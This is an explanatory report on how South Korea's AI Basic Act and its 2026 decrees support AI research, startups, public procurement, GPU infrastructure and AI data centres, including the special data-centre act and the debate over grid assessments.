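Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) summarises the detailed rules that the ministry published in draft on 21 May 2026. Founders of an institute must meet conditions on equipment, staff and finances, and the state can then support the institute with research money, infrastructure and administrative help. The public had until 19 June to comment, and the ministry planned to bring the rules into force on 21 July, after legal review and Cabinet approval.

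The delayed parts of the December 2025 amendment took effect that day, as Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported. Founders had little practical basis for applying before then because the decree had not yet set the conditions. The scheme was therefore less than five months old at the start of December 2026.

Korean companies can already do AI research without this permission. LG AI Research, for example, existed long before Article 22-2. The new status is presumably attractive mainly for the state support, and Shin & Kim advises universities and companies to study the conditions with that in mind. The status also lets the ministry check that an institute has real staff and equipment before the institute receives public money. However, strict conditions would favour large companies and established universities, which need the help least.

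Article 22-3 covers research institutions "for securing artificial intelligence technology", in KLRI's translation of its title. It is probably the legal basis for a national institute, since Article 22-2 covers institutes founded by universities and companies. MLex reported that the amendment, which merged nine bills, put into law a national AI research institute that the government had already announced. It also reported that the amendment was largely meant to give a legal basis to initiatives the government had announced after the Assembly passed the original Act.

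The government wanted the institute before the Assembly gave it a legal basis, so the institute is weak evidence that the Act causes new research.

### Training Koreans and attracting foreigners

Article 21 makes the science ministry responsible for training AI specialists in Korea. It also lets the ministry pursue policies to attract experts from abroad. The ministry may:

- keep track of AI expertise around the world
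- build international networks
- help foreign experts find work in Korea
- support cooperation with foreign institutions and international organisations

CSET's short introduction to the law mentions the incentives for foreign experts first, but the measures the law lists are mostly about information and contacts. A Korean laboratory may find it useful to know who works on robot learning in Toronto, but the researcher will also want a good salary, computing power and a visa. The relevant article does not specify a salary or number of posts, and the justice ministry is responsible for visas.

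The duty to train Koreans is worded more strongly, but it has the same weakness as the duty to write a master plan, because Article 21 sets no number of graduates or course places. The ministry could meet it with a large programme or a small one, so the number of specialists Korea trains will depend much more on the master plan and the yearly budget than on the article's wording.

The December 2025 amendment added a legal basis for supporting AI professionals and for teaching people to use AI, according to Digital Today. The provision on professionals needed no decree and took effect on 22 January 2026.

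The May 2026 draft decree would let the state and local governments pay some or all of the cost of AI products and services for science and engineering personnel, and for people at universities outside the Seoul region. This benefit comes under the Act's rules on access to AI rather than Article 21, but it could also help with training. A student in Gwangju who can't afford an expensive coding agent would otherwise learn with weaker tools than a classmate who can. Shin & Kim advises universities to prepare guidance and application procedures early so that their students and staff receive the money.

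## Support for startups, small firms and AI adoption

Research, data and training add to the supply of Korean AI, while Articles 16 to 19, 22 and 26 of the AI Basic Act mostly deal with demand for it and the companies that sell it. The original articles gave the state wide powers to help but few binding duties. The December 2025 amendment added a duty concerning the state's own purchases, effective from 21 July 2026.

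| Article | What the state must do | What the state may do |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (adoption) | Give AI products priority consideration in public purchasing | Help firms and public bodies with products, advice, training and costs |
| 17 (small firms) | Give small firms priority in AI support | – |
| 17-2 (users' costs) | – | Pay some or all of the cost for people who have difficulty using AI |
| 18 (startups) | – | Support founders with training, commercialisation and finance; use the fund of funds |
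| 19 (other industries) | Adopt policies to bring AI into other industries | Favour such projects in state research |
| 22 (selling abroad) | Follow AI trends abroad and promote cooperation | Help firms to expand overseas |
| 26 (association) | – | Subsidise the industry association's work |

### Help for firms and users

Article 16 covers businesses and public institutions. According to ITIF's summary, the state and local governments may help develop and distribute AI products, offer advice and training, especially to small and venture firms, and contribute to the cost of adoption. A parts maker that wanted AI to spot faulty components could get a consultant, a course for its staff and part of the price of the software, but it would have no right to this help because the article authorises it without requiring it.

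Article 17 requires the government to consider small and medium-sized firms first when it offers AI support. It does not reserve a share of the money for them, so an official could still fund a large company after considering smaller ones.

Firms can also apply to programmes run by local governments and ministries other than the science ministry. On 21 July 2026, the day the amendment took effect, Gangwon Technopark, a regional agency, invited health and biotechnology firms in Gangwon province to develop and test AI. Its notice, *강원 바이오·헬스케어 AI 대전환 실증기업 모집 추가공고* (2026), carries the names of the minister for small firms and start-ups, the provincial governor and two mayors. It offers 350 million won for manufacturing AI and 150 million won for health AI, with two places in each category. Recipients must match the grant, with 30% of their contribution in cash and the rest in kind, which may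 deter some of the firms that most need the money.

Such programmes have multiplied so fast that firms have trouble finding them. On 4 August the science ministry and the Korea AI and Software Industry Association (KOSA) opened AX360° ("AX" is the usual Korean shorthand for AI transformation), a website that lists them alongside GPUs, models, data and Korean suppliers. Shin & Kim's *AX 원스톱 지원 포털 『AX360°』 서비스 개시* (2026) explains that the information had been scattered across ministry and company websites.

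Article 17-2 extends the help to individuals. The May 2026 draft decree let the state and local governments pay AI costs for many more people than the students and scientists already mentioned. Shin & Kim lists people with disabilities, people aged 65 or over, welfare recipients, women who have interrupted their careers, job seekers, and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* adds people in farming and fisheries. The ministry told the newspaper that unequal access to expensive, powerful AI services could create social gaps.

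Digital Today described the amendment as help for people whose economic circumstances make AI hard to use, but the draft defines several groups by age, occupation or region, so a wealthy pensioner could qualify. Article 17-2 allows this help but does not require it, so a ministry can still limit its own programme to people on low incomes. The amendment's one duty in this area is to take the views of these "AI-vulnerable" groups into account in national AI policy.

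### Other industries and foreign markets

Article 19 directs the government to bring AI into other industries but doesn't specify which industries or how much to do. Other instruments are more specific about factories. The government published its Manufacturing AI 2030 strategy in the summer of 2026 to carry out the AI Action Plan. The industry ministry spent about six months on it with two other ministries and 23 outside experts, Shin & Kim reports. A separate statute also covers AI in industry and has its own committee, whose mandate grew on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Industrial Digital Transformation and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence*. The industry ministry could pursue most of this agenda without Article 19.

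Under Article 22, the government may help companies expand abroad with information, joint research, international standards, foreign investment and marketing. It may delegate this work to public or private institutions and subsidise them. Marketing help is of limited use to a young company without a customer who can vouch for its product. A Korean public body could be that customer, which is one reason the new purchasing rule is important despite its modest wording.

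### The purchasing rule

Article 16(3) requires public bodies to give priority consideration to AI products and services when they buy products or order services. Officials will have to look at AI alternatives when they plan a project, draw up its budget and write the request for proposals, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 공공조달 문턱 낮아졌지만…"납품 후 책임까지 따져야"* (2026).

A public body that has seriously considered an AI product may still buy something else. The rule favours AI over other products, but accounts of it mention no preference for Korean AI over foreign AI. This is surprising, since the aim is to build up Korean industry. The government may have wanted to avoid trade disputes, and most of the smaller suppliers that apply will presumably be Korean anyway.

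Other measures do favour domestic products. In July 2026, a portal called Konavi began showing public buyers Korean AI and software, with examples of real installations. According to 한 (2026), *공공 발주 돕는 AI·SW 포털 '코나비' 첫선…국산 솔루션 한눈에*, the portal is meant to reduce habitual buying of foreign products.

The Enforcement Decree determines which products benefit from Article 16(3). Under the May draft, a product could qualify if the industry association confirmed that it uses AI, or if the science ministry added it by public notice, which lets the ministry respond quickly to new kinds of AI.

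Article 26 provides for the association, a non-profit body. Besides confirming products, it can compile statistics, run shared facilities, help firms abroad and educate the public. KOSA, the trade association for Korean software and AI companies, had taken on this role by June 2026, according to *AI 법정단체 출범한 KOSA, AI·산업 융합 협력 생태계 구축 나서* (남, 2026).

KOSA, a trade association, helps decide which companies, including its own members, get an advantage in public sales. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards and testing body, carries out the technical review, which should limit favouritism. But KOSA still receives the applications, and it also helps present suppliers to customers through AX360°. It would be reassuring if KOSA published its refusals and the reasons for them.

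### Protection for officials

The amendment tries to make buying AI less risky for public officials, who rarely get into trouble for choosing a familiar product, even if a newer one would have worked better. If a public body loses money because it bought or used AI, the officials responsible do not have to compensate it unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

As Digital Today describes it, the exemption covers what officials owe their own institution. It doesn't settle claims by members of the public harmed by the AI, and it doesn't protect the supplier. Officials may also worry about a critical audit or a missed promotion, neither of which involves compensation.

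Gross negligence is a sensible threshold for liability. The exemption should protect an official who tests a product and checks its security, even if the product later fails, but not one who ignores obvious warnings. The cases in between are quite uncertain, particularly because few officials can judge an AI product themselves. Clear guidance on what to check before buying would probably reassure them more than the exemption alone.

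### Investment through the fund of funds

Article 18 lets the government support startup founders with training, help in bringing products to market, and finance, and support institutions that back AI founders. Under the December 2025 amendment, the head of a central ministry or agency may also use the state's venture capital fund of funds to support AI startups, after consulting the minister for small firms and startups.

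Under the decree, the ministry asks Korea Venture Investment, the public company that manages the fund of funds, to draw up a plan for investing in AI. The request must reflect the consultation with the minister. Korea Venture Investment would then put money into private venture funds, whose managers choose the companies.

This arrangement keeps ministries from picking startups themselves, which is mostly good, because officials have little experience judging young companies and are open to political pressure. But it also means that after a ministry makes a request, several more decisions are needed before a startup receives any money. Article 18 doesn't require any ministry to make a request, and it sets no amount.

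Digital Today reported that the amendment also allows a public fund for AI startups, in which ordinary people could invest alongside the state and local governments. Summaries of the decree by Shin & Kim and Asia Business Daily cover only the fund of funds, so it is unclear how the public fund would work or who would bear its losses. Small savers would need to know this before investing, because most startups fail.

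### Did the final decree change the draft?

The Cabinet approved the final decree on 14 July 2026, a week before it took effect. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), which draws on the ministry's statement, lists the subjects it covers:

- the AI products that receive priority consideration
- AI-vulnerable groups, and the people eligible for help with costs
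- startup support through the fund of funds
- AI research institutes

The May draft covered the same subjects. Reports from September also match the draft on the roles of KOSA and TTA, so the ministry kept the main design of the confirmation scheme. MLex's short summary does not show whether the ministry changed individual clauses, such as the list of people who can receive help with costs.

### An example: selling software to a city

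Suppose a startup has built software that checks the forms and drawings in building-permit applications and flags missing documents and inconsistent figures. The founders want to sell it to a city government but have never sold to a public body.

Applicants first request confirmation from KOSA. TTA then reviews the paperwork, watches a demonstration and inspects the technology on site. The procedure takes at most 45 days. The reviewers check whether the product runs on AI and works with other systems, but they do not certify that it catches every missing document. Bang Seok-ho, who heads the AI industry centre at the law firm Lin, told a seminar in September that confirmation does not guarantee that a product is safe or reliable.

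The city appears to fall under the purchasing rule, because the Act's term "National Institutions," in CSET's translation, seems to include local governments. If the city plans a new permit system, it should therefore consider products like the startup's before it settles on ordinary software. The law doesn't guarantee the startup a sale, since the city could still decide that its staff can check the forms well enough, that a rival's product is better, or that it has no money this year.

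Confirmation does make the startup's path easier in other ways, which ZDNet Korea sets out:

- Under a multiple-supplier contract, public bodies order from a list of approved companies. The state used to require at least three competing suppliers for such a contract, and for confirmed AI products it now requires two.
- In some reviews of bidders, a confirmed product earns an extra 1.5 points for technology.
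- For standing contracts that fix a unit price for commercial software, the requirement to show past deliveries is now looser.

The change to past deliveries probably helps this startup most, because it has none. The lower number of suppliers helps only if at least one other company sells a similar product. The extra points could decide a close contest, but they won't be enough for a product that is much worse or more expensive than its rivals.

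Suppose the city buys the software, and six months later an update causes it to overlook missing fire-safety documents. The city has to recheck hundreds of applications at its own expense. The official who bought the software doesn't have to repay the city unless she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. But the city may try to recover the money from the startup, and whether it succeeds will depend largely on the contract. An applicant who lost money because of the delay might also make a claim.

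Bang wants buyers and suppliers to agree before they sign on who pays for new data and updates, who keeps performance up to standard, and who is responsible for a security breach. He argues that ordinary purchasing, in which a buyer inspects a product once and accepts delivery, doesn't suit software that keeps changing. A large supplier can afford lawyers and insurance for these risks, but a startup with ten employees may have to accept whatever terms the city offers.

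With one city as a customer, the founders look for investment. The city cannot use the new route to the fund of funds, because only the heads of central agencies can request an investment plan. If the science ministry requests one, and Korea Venture Investment puts money into a suitable private fund, the founders can pitch to that fund's manager. The contract with the city should strengthen their pitch, but nobody has to invest.

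If the startup's software also helps decide who receives a public service, the startup could face extra duties, because Article 2 of the Act includes AI for "qualification verification and determination" in public services among its high-impact uses. This would be serious for many young companies, since only 2% of Korean AI startups had formal plans for complying with the Act before it took effect, according to a survey that KoreaTechDesk cites.

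### Stronger routes under older rules

Procurement law gives startups a better route to public contracts without competitive bidding than the AI Basic Act does. Ministries can designate a product as innovative, and public bodies may then negotiate directly with its maker. 스마트도시협회's *국토교통부 혁신제품 사전평가 공고(2026년 3차)* (2026), a notice for companies in smart-city projects, mentions a designation period of three years. A notice on Smart City Korea offered the same benefit on 13 December 2024, about two weeks before the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act.

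The Public Procurement Service, the state's central purchasing agency, can also designate a small firm's product as "excellent". Metabuild, which makes software for connecting AI to other systems, obtained this status for its MESIM AX platform in autumn 2026. Public bodies can now buy the platform through a negotiated contract, according to 김 (2026) in *메타빌드, AI통합연계플랫폼 'MESIM AX' 조달청 우수제품 지정*.

These designations are harder to obtain than a confirmation that a product uses AI. The innovative-product route, for instance, uses a technology-readiness scale and requires a prototype that can work in real operating conditions. Bang thinks this suits AI poorly, because the test applies at delivery and the model keeps improving afterwards. Still, some proof that the product works seems reasonable when the reward is a contract without competition.

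Like the rest of the Act, the new rule in principle excludes defence, so a company that has proven its AI in a city hall has no legal path to supplying the armed forces. Bang contrasts this with the United States, where public buyers must by law first look for a suitable commercial product. He wants Korea to connect its civilian, public and defence markets in a similar way.

### Take-up so far

In early December 2026, when the purchasing rule was four and a half months old, the known confirmations included two products from 42Maru, a Korean AI company, according to ZDNet Korea's *포티투마루, 정부 공인 AI 제품·서비스로 공공 진출 탄력* (2026). One is a small language model that answers questions and drafts documents on networks cut off from the internet. The other searches an institution's own files, including scanned pages, and passes the relevant passages to a language model. Both are fairly similar to the permit-checking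 software in the example.

There are no known totals for products confirmed, purchases made because of Article 16(3), or money invested through the fund of funds at a ministry's request. 42Maru announced its confirmations on 16 September as the basis for future sales to ministries, local governments and other public bodies, so even its case is not yet evidence of purchases.

Public bodies were already buying and building AI. The science ministry and other ministries had 28 public-sector AI projects under way in May 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *공공 인공지능 전환(AX) 본격화* (2026). One of them, which the science ministry selected in 2025, before the purchasing rule existed, helps the food safety ministry inspect imported food. Two companies are developing it between December 2025 and December 2026, on a budget of 2.55 billion won.

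The Public Procurement Service is also building a system that uses generative AI to check tender notices for possible breaches of contract law. The Electronic Times's *조달청, AI로 자체입찰 전수 점검…공공조달 공정성 높인다* (2026) reports that the project came through an interior ministry competition. There is clearly some demand for document-checking software, but Article 16(3) does not account for all of it.

The Assembly has also passed a law on AI in public administration, which MLex's *South Korea enacts law to foster public-sector AI development, use* calls the Public AI Act. Once several laws promote the same purchases, it will be harder to tell which of them affected what buyers chose. The government could help by recording, for each purchase, whether the product had a confirmation and whether the buyer would otherwise have chosen something else.

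### Slow projects and one-off pilots

Priority consideration does little to shorten public projects. At a forum in the National Assembly on 10 August 2026, speakers discussed a process in which four years can pass between planning and the start of the main project. By then, a product that a city chose in its original plan could be badly out of date, and a startup could be bankrupt. 최 (2026), in *기획부터 본사업까지 4년…낡은 조달 혁신 없인 '공공 AX' 성공없다*, reports calls at the forum for several fast tracks.

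The forum also considered how to write orders and contracts that suit AI, according to 남 (2026), in *[현장] 공공 AX 확산, 관건은 '제도'…AI 특성 맞는 발주·계약 체계 갖춰야*. This overlaps with Bang's concern about responsibility after delivery. If a contract treats the software as finished at delivery, the supplier has little reason to improve it later, and the buyer has no budget for improvements.

Kim Sook-kyung, a professor at KAIST, a science and technology university, makes the related criticism that the state pays for too many one-off systems and trials. A company earns some revenue from building a pilot, but it needs repeat customers to gain operating experience and collect the data that would improve its product. 한 (2026), in *AI 예산만 늘려선 강국 못 된다…공공SW 조달 구조 바꿔야*, reports her view that state spending on AI will not make the Korean software industry competitive unless the state changes how it buys software.

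Her argument suggests that the purchasing rule is better judged by how many cities buy and renew each product than by how many products are confirmed. One product that ten cities buy and renew is worth more to the industry than ten that are each abandoned after a trial in a single city. The rule could encourage such repeat purchases if it leads officials to look for existing products before they commission new ones.

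### Should small firms come first?

ITIF wants the Assembly to remove the priority for small firms from Article 17. It wants the government to support companies of every size according to what they do well. Startups would experiment and help spread AI, while larger companies would receive support for expensive research, growth and sales abroad.

ITIF's main argument is that if the government steers money away from large companies, Korea may end up with many promising inventions and few companies that can sell them around the world. Large Korean companies carry out most of the country's AI investment and have the factories, capital and foreign customers that a startup lacks. ITIF therefore also wants the ministry to apply Articles 18 and 19 without automatically favouring small firms.

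One argument for supporting small and medium-sized firms is that they create many jobs and spread digital technology through the wider economy. ITIF itself concedes this, citing the OECD's 2023 review of Korean innovation policy. A country with excellent AI laboratories can gain little from them if most of its workplaces do not use the results.

Small firms find it harder to adopt AI. A conglomerate can hire engineers, test several products and absorb a failed project, while a small manufacturer may have nobody who can tell a good product from a bad one. A subsidy also changes less at a large company, which would often have bought the AI anyway. Subsidizing small firms first will therefore usually get more firms to use AI for each won spent.

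Article 17's priority for small firms is mostly sensible for help with adoption. ITIF's argument is stronger for projects that only a large organisation can carry out, such as training a very large model or putting AI into a shipyard. Spreading the money for such projects thinly among small firms would waste much of it. Priority for small firms can also discourage growth if a company loses its support as soon as it passes a size limit, so it would be better to reduce the support gradually.

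However, ITIF probably overstates how restrictive Article 17 is. The article requires officials to consider small firms first in AI support policies, but it doesn't forbid support for large ones. The purchasing rule is closer to what ITIF wants, since published accounts of confirmation mention no limit on company size. A large company could obtain the same 1.5 points as a startup, and it would also have a longer record of deliveries and a bigger sales team.

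## Support for computing centres, clusters and test sites

Articles 23 to 25 of the AI Basic Act deal with clusters of AI companies, equipment for testing their products, and data centres. A small company that wants to train its own model may need computing power more than advice or a grant.

| Article | What the state must do | What the state may do |
|---|---|---|
| 23 (clusters) | Cancel a designation that someone obtained by fraud | Designate and support clusters; appoint an agency to run the support; cancel a designation that is unlikely to achieve its purpose |
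| 24 (test sites) | – | Build and run test facilities; open existing ones to AI developers |
| 25 (data centres) | Adopt policies to promote AI data centres | Support construction and operation; help small firms and research institutes use the centres; support regional balance |

Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* states that national and local governments "may promote" clusters under Article 23. The Enforcement Decree sets the criteria for designation, but meeting them does not entitle a city to be chosen. A designated cluster can receive administrative, financial and technical help. The article imposes a firm duty only in cases of fraud. If a cluster disappoints, the authorities may leave its designation in place, and they probably will, since few politicians want to take that status away from a city.

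Article 24 is for companies that have a product but nowhere to test it. The maker of an inspection robot, for example, needs a production line, measuring equipment and someone to run the trial. A shared site can spread the cost of these over many firms, and the test results can help a firm that later seeks safety certification for its product. The state may build such sites or open those that public institutions already have, but it is not required to do either.

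Article 25 is the strongest of the three because it requires the government to act. The Ministry of Science and ICT's contents list gives its official English title as "Implementation of policy measures related to AI data centers". The government must have such policies, but it does not have to build a data centre or reserve computing time for small firms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* counts help for data centres as part of the Act's "substantial public support" for private AI development, although Article 25 does not specify an amount.

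### Gwangju, a cluster older than the Act

Gwangju, a large city in the south-west, began building an AI cluster in 2020. By the end of 2024 it had invested 426.9 billion won, partly in a National AI Data Center, according to Asia Business Daily's *"AI Basic Act" Passed by National Assembly... Gwangju "AI Cluster" Gains Momentum*. The city planned to spend another 900 billion won by 2029 on a second phase, the AX Demonstration Valley, where companies would test AI in practice. The central government had also agreed with the city to pay 70% of the cost of building a school for pupils gifted in AI.

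Gwangju helped to shape the Act, although the Act did not create the city's cluster. Asia Business Daily's *Joincheol Jo* reports that Jo In-cheol, a lawmaker who led one of the earlier bills, said the city had requested the clauses on a dedicated agency and on administrative and financial support. The Act also treats an existing body as a designated cluster agency if it runs on government funding and meets conditions in the decree. City officials expected this clause to benefit their own agency, the Gwangju Artificial Intelligence Industry Convergence Project Group. It mattered to them because the ministry might otherwise have given the role to another body.

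In the first quarter of 2025, the cluster's data centre in Gwangju supported 121 projects with 416 GPUs, according to the government's follow-up plan of 15 April 2025. That is an average of three to four GPUs each if all the projects ran at once. A small firm can adapt an existing model to its factory's data with that many, but training a large model from scratch takes hundreds or thousands.

Gwangju also hoped the Act would help it attract the much larger National AI Computing Center, but it lost the contest to a neighbouring province.

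### Renting and buying GPUs

In its plan of 20 February 2025, the committee that preceded the Strategy Committee found that Korea had far too little computing power to develop high-performance models. Under the April follow-up plan, the state would rent GPUs immediately, buy about 10,000 by the end of the year, open a new supercomputer in the first half of 2026 and have a national centre running by 2027.

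| Stage in the April 2025 plan | GPUs | Cost | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes already under way | 1,166 | 28.8 billion won, excluding Gwangju | Small firms, large research projects, Gwangju's users |
| Extra rental in 2025 | 2,600 | 172.3 billion won | 2,000 for developers of foundation models, 600 mainly for small firms |
| Purchase in 2025 | About 10,000 | 1.46 trillion won | Model developers, companies, universities and institutes |
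| Sixth national supercomputer | About 8,500 | Not in the plan | Mainly researchers |

The purchase cost an average of 146 million won per GPU (1.46 trillion divided by 10,000), or about $100,000. That is well above the price of a chip alone because the money also had to cover servers and a system for running the GPUs together.

The plan set aside 157.6 billion won to rent 2,000 GPUs for model developers in 2025 only, and the developers were to move to state-owned GPUs in 2026. The rentals came to 78.8 million won per GPU, more than half the cost of buying one. The comparison is rough because the chips were not all the same type and an owner also has to pay for electricity and repairs. Still, buying made sense if the state expected to need the GPUs for several years.

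Cloud companies would buy the GPUs with state money and install them in spare space in their own data centres, but the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, a public body, would own them. This was quicker than waiting for a new building. Officials also considered requiring the companies to buy some Korean AI chips, and later moving the state's GPUs to the national centre.

Developers of foundation models could ask for the type of GPU they wanted. The plan proposed to keep their contribution as low as possible, depending on the company's size and whether it would release its model openly. Other companies, universities and research institutes would share the rest.

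In July 2025 the science ministry chose NHN Cloud, Naver Cloud and Kakao to supply the GPUs. They offered about 13,000 for the same 1.46 trillion won, roughly 10,000 of them Nvidia B200s and the rest older H200s. This lowered the nominal cost to about 112 million won per GPU. But the companies could keep some of the capacity for their own services, so the number left for state programmes was closer to the planned 10,000, and the actual saving was smaller.

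The government's 2026 budget covers a further 15,000 GPUs. If the government obtains all of them, it will have bought about 28,000 in two years, against the AI Action Plan's goal of at least 50,000 by the end of 2028. The supercomputer would bring the total to about 36,500 if the government counts it towards the goal. Either way, the target looks achievable if later budgets are similar.

The government announced the 2025 purchases nine months before the AI Basic Act took effect and paid for them through a supplementary budget, so it did not need Article 25 for any of them.

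### The National AI Computing Center

The government designed the national centre as a joint company between the state and private investors. It would combine advanced GPUs with Korean AI chips, whose share was to rise to as much as 50% by 2030. The April 2025 plan had a precise timetable:

- bids by the end of May 2025
- technical and financial reviews by August
- the joint company by October
- the start of work in November
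- opening by 2027

In March, about 800 people, including representatives of Nvidia, OpenAI and AMD, attended a conference connected with the project. Nobody had bid when the tender closed at the end of May. The ministry repeated the tender in June on the same terms and again received no bids.

Companies had several reasons to stay away. The public sector would have held 51% of the joint company, so private investors would have put in large sums without gaining control. They could also have been forced to buy out the state's shares later. A centre that had to fill half its capacity with Korean chips might have struggled to find customers, since most developers write their software for Nvidia chips.

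In September 2025 the ministry opened a third tender that met most of these objections. It cut the public share to below 30%, dropped the buy-out clause and no longer required a fixed share of Korean chips. One consortium applied. It was led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, and included Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT. The consortium chose a site at Solaseado, a development in Haenam on the coast of South Jeolla province. The plan was for 15,000 GPUs by 2028, when the centre would open, and 50,000 by 2030.

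Gwangju's politicians were angry because the city had campaigned for the centre and already had a cluster. But the companies were investing their own money, and Haenam had cheap land and plenty of solar power nearby. A cluster designation allows the state to support a place but does not oblige private investors to build there.

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said on 29 May 2026 that construction would begin in the second half of the year, Asia Business Daily reported. That is between eight months and a little over a year later than originally planned. Most of the delay comes from the failed tenders, which suggests that the state's terms held the project back more than any gap in the law did.

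The weaker commitment to Korean chips is a drawback of the compromise. The state had wanted the centre to be a guaranteed large customer for makers of neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed specifically for AI. It still funds trials of Korean AI chips, and the April 2025 plan raised that year's spending on them from 29.8 billion to 75.2 billion won. A separate programme will spend 403.1 billion won by 2030 on hardware and software for data centres that use Korean AI chips. Trials can show that a chip works, but manufacturers also need orders, and the third tender let the consortium decide whether to buy Korean chips.

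### The agreement with Nvidia

Nvidia announced on 31 October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to Korea. The government was to receive only about a fifth of them:

| Buyer | GPUs (approximate maximum) |
|---|---|
| Government | 50,000 |
| Samsung | 50,000 |
| SK Group | 50,000 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 |
| Naver | 60,000 |

Samsung, SK and Hyundai intended to use their GPUs largely in their own factories and vehicles. A startup in Gwangju does not get access to these GPUs simply because they are in Korea, so the total number of GPUs is a poor measure of access for small firms, one of the aims of Article 25.

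Most of the 260,000 chips in the agreement had presumably not been delivered by May 2026. Bae described that total in May as a number to secure by 2030, and Asia Business Daily's account of his press conference includes no figure for chips already received. He said that private investment in infrastructure had been too low, but that companies were now discussing investments that would take the country beyond the target.

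### Why Article 25 was not enough

A company that has the money and the chips can still wait years for a building and a power connection. Article 25 offers limited help because a government policy cannot override the permits and technical requirements in other statutes. Lawmakers therefore began proposing a special act on AI data centres in May 2025, before the AI Basic Act took effect.

The council of Gyeonggi province, 경기도의회 (2026), summarises the reasoning behind a bill of 8 January 2026. Large technology companies abroad were building data centres that use gigawatts of electricity, with generous help from their governments, while Korean rules did not take account of how much power AI needs. Electricity law was a particular obstacle because it allowed generating companies to sell directly to users only within narrow limits. Even a data centre next to a power station could be unable to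 buy its electricity.

The Assembly merged six bills, four from the ruling party's side and two from the opposition's, into the Special Act on the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Industry, which it passed on 7 May 2026. The government promulgated the Act on 9 June. It takes effect on 10 March 2027, so no data centre had benefited from it by early December 2026.

The special act builds on the AI Basic Act in one respect. It defines an AI data centre as a facility under Article 25 that meets further criteria for equipment and size, as Shin & Kim explains. Otherwise it does what Article 25 could not, by changing how other laws apply:

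- **Permits:** A developer can apply to the science ministry for all the main permits at once, including the building permit. The Strategy Committee must first review and approve the use of this procedure, according to Asia Business Daily's *AIDC Special Act Passes National Assembly* (2026).
- **Deadlines:** If the responsible authority has not refused a permit by the end of the review period, the developer has it from the next day. The period is 150 days for the assessment of a project's effect on the power grid and 90 days for talks on its energy use.
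- **Direct purchase:** A renewable power producer can sell electricity straight to a data centre without going through the power market.
- **Grid assessment:** Centres outside the capital region are exempt up to a certain size. The exemption covers new buildings, extensions and older data centres that switch to AI.
- **Building standards:** The decree can relax requirements for lifts, parking spaces and artworks, which lawmakers wrote for buildings full of people rather than servers.

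The government had already tried to address the last point without a statute. In April 2025 it began advising local authorities to exclude server rooms from the floor area that determines how many lifts a building needs, and to ask for no more than the legal minimum of public art. Authorities could ignore that advice. The special act gives developers firmer assurance, although the details still depend on the decree.

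The deadline rule will probably help most when an application is delayed only because nobody has processed it. It will help less when the authority has a real objection, because an official who is running out of time can refuse the application. If an overworked office lets 150 days pass, however, a centre could obtain approval by default before anyone has finished checking whether the local grid can support it.

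Lawmakers also considered letting data centres outside the capital region buy electricity directly from plants that burn liquefied natural gas. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee removed this clause over concern that tying power stations to particular customers would burden the national grid. This was a big loss for developers, because data centres run day and night while solar and wind power vary with the weather. A centre that buys renewable power directly will usually still need the grid or a lot of storage.

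### Electricity and the capital region

Korean data centres cluster around Seoul, close to customers and engineers, but much of the country's spare generating capacity is elsewhere. Bringing the power to Seoul requires new transmission lines and substations, which are slow to build and unpopular with people along the route. Since 2024, projects that need 10 megawatts or more have had to pass a grid impact assessment.

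In November 2026 the climate and energy ministry proposed making that assessment harder to pass near Seoul. The pass mark for data centres would rise from 70 to 75 points in the capital region and stay at 70 elsewhere, Edaily reported. The higher mark would also apply to developers who have already submitted their assessment and are awaiting a decision. The industry objects that the stricter rule singles out one type of business, according to the Electronic Times. The industry has a point about fairness to developers who planned for the old mark, but targeting data centres is not arbitrary, because they account for most of the new demand.

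On 20 November the science ministry published the draft decree for the special act. It would exempt centres outside the capital region from the power assessment if their contracted supply is no more than 50 megawatts (박, 2026, *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*). Developers had hoped for a broader exemption. In September officials were still discussing one for centres of up to 100 megawatts (최, 2026, *AIDC 가르는 '기술기준' 나왔다*). They were also planning to let a centre qualify as an AI data centre based on either the amount of power it uses or the share of that power that goes to AI equipment.

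A 50-megawatt centre could run roughly 20,000 GPUs, given that a server with eight B200 GPUs uses up to about 14 kilowatts and cooling and other equipment add perhaps a third. That would cover the opening stage of a project like the one in Haenam, but not 50,000 GPUs, and the centre would be far smaller than the gigawatt centres that lawmakers cited to justify the special act.

The government plans a fast track that would assess those larger projects first. Edaily's *AI데이터센터 전력평가 '급행열차' 탄다…GW급도 우선 처리* (2026) reports that developers in special zones for AI data centres would also skip the non-technical part of the assessment. That seems a sensible compromise, since the technical part is the one that protects the grid.

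A wide exemption could also encourage speculation. Data centres made up 93% of the volume in applications for grid assessment, according to 최 (2026), in *“AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터*. The early version of the decree had no rule against obtaining permission and then not building. A speculator could occupy a good site outside the capital region and sell it later, while a company with chips and customers would have to look elsewhere. The government could prevent much of this by cancelling the exemption for any project that doesn't start construction within a set time.

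The price of electricity matters as well as access to it. The lawmaker Eo Ki-gu pointed out in October 2026 that a new data centre uses little power at first because it installs servers and finds customers gradually. He wants the basic electricity charge for new centres to reflect their peak demand in this early period. He also called for a grid code, a set of technical rules for connecting to the network, as soon as possible.

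These measures do not add electricity generation or transmission capacity. A group of ministries began meeting monthly in July 2026 to work on the supply of land, power, water and finance for the largest private projects, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 지원을 위한 범부처 종합 지원 TF 본격 가동* (2026). The group's success will matter more to a gigawatt project than an exemption from paperwork.

### Residents' objections

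People who live near a planned data centre have different concerns from grid operators. In the western part of Yeongdeungpo, a crowded district of Seoul, four centres are operating and nine more are on the way, some of them next to a school, according to figures from the local lawmaker, Chae Hyun-il, cited in 최 (2026), *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?*.

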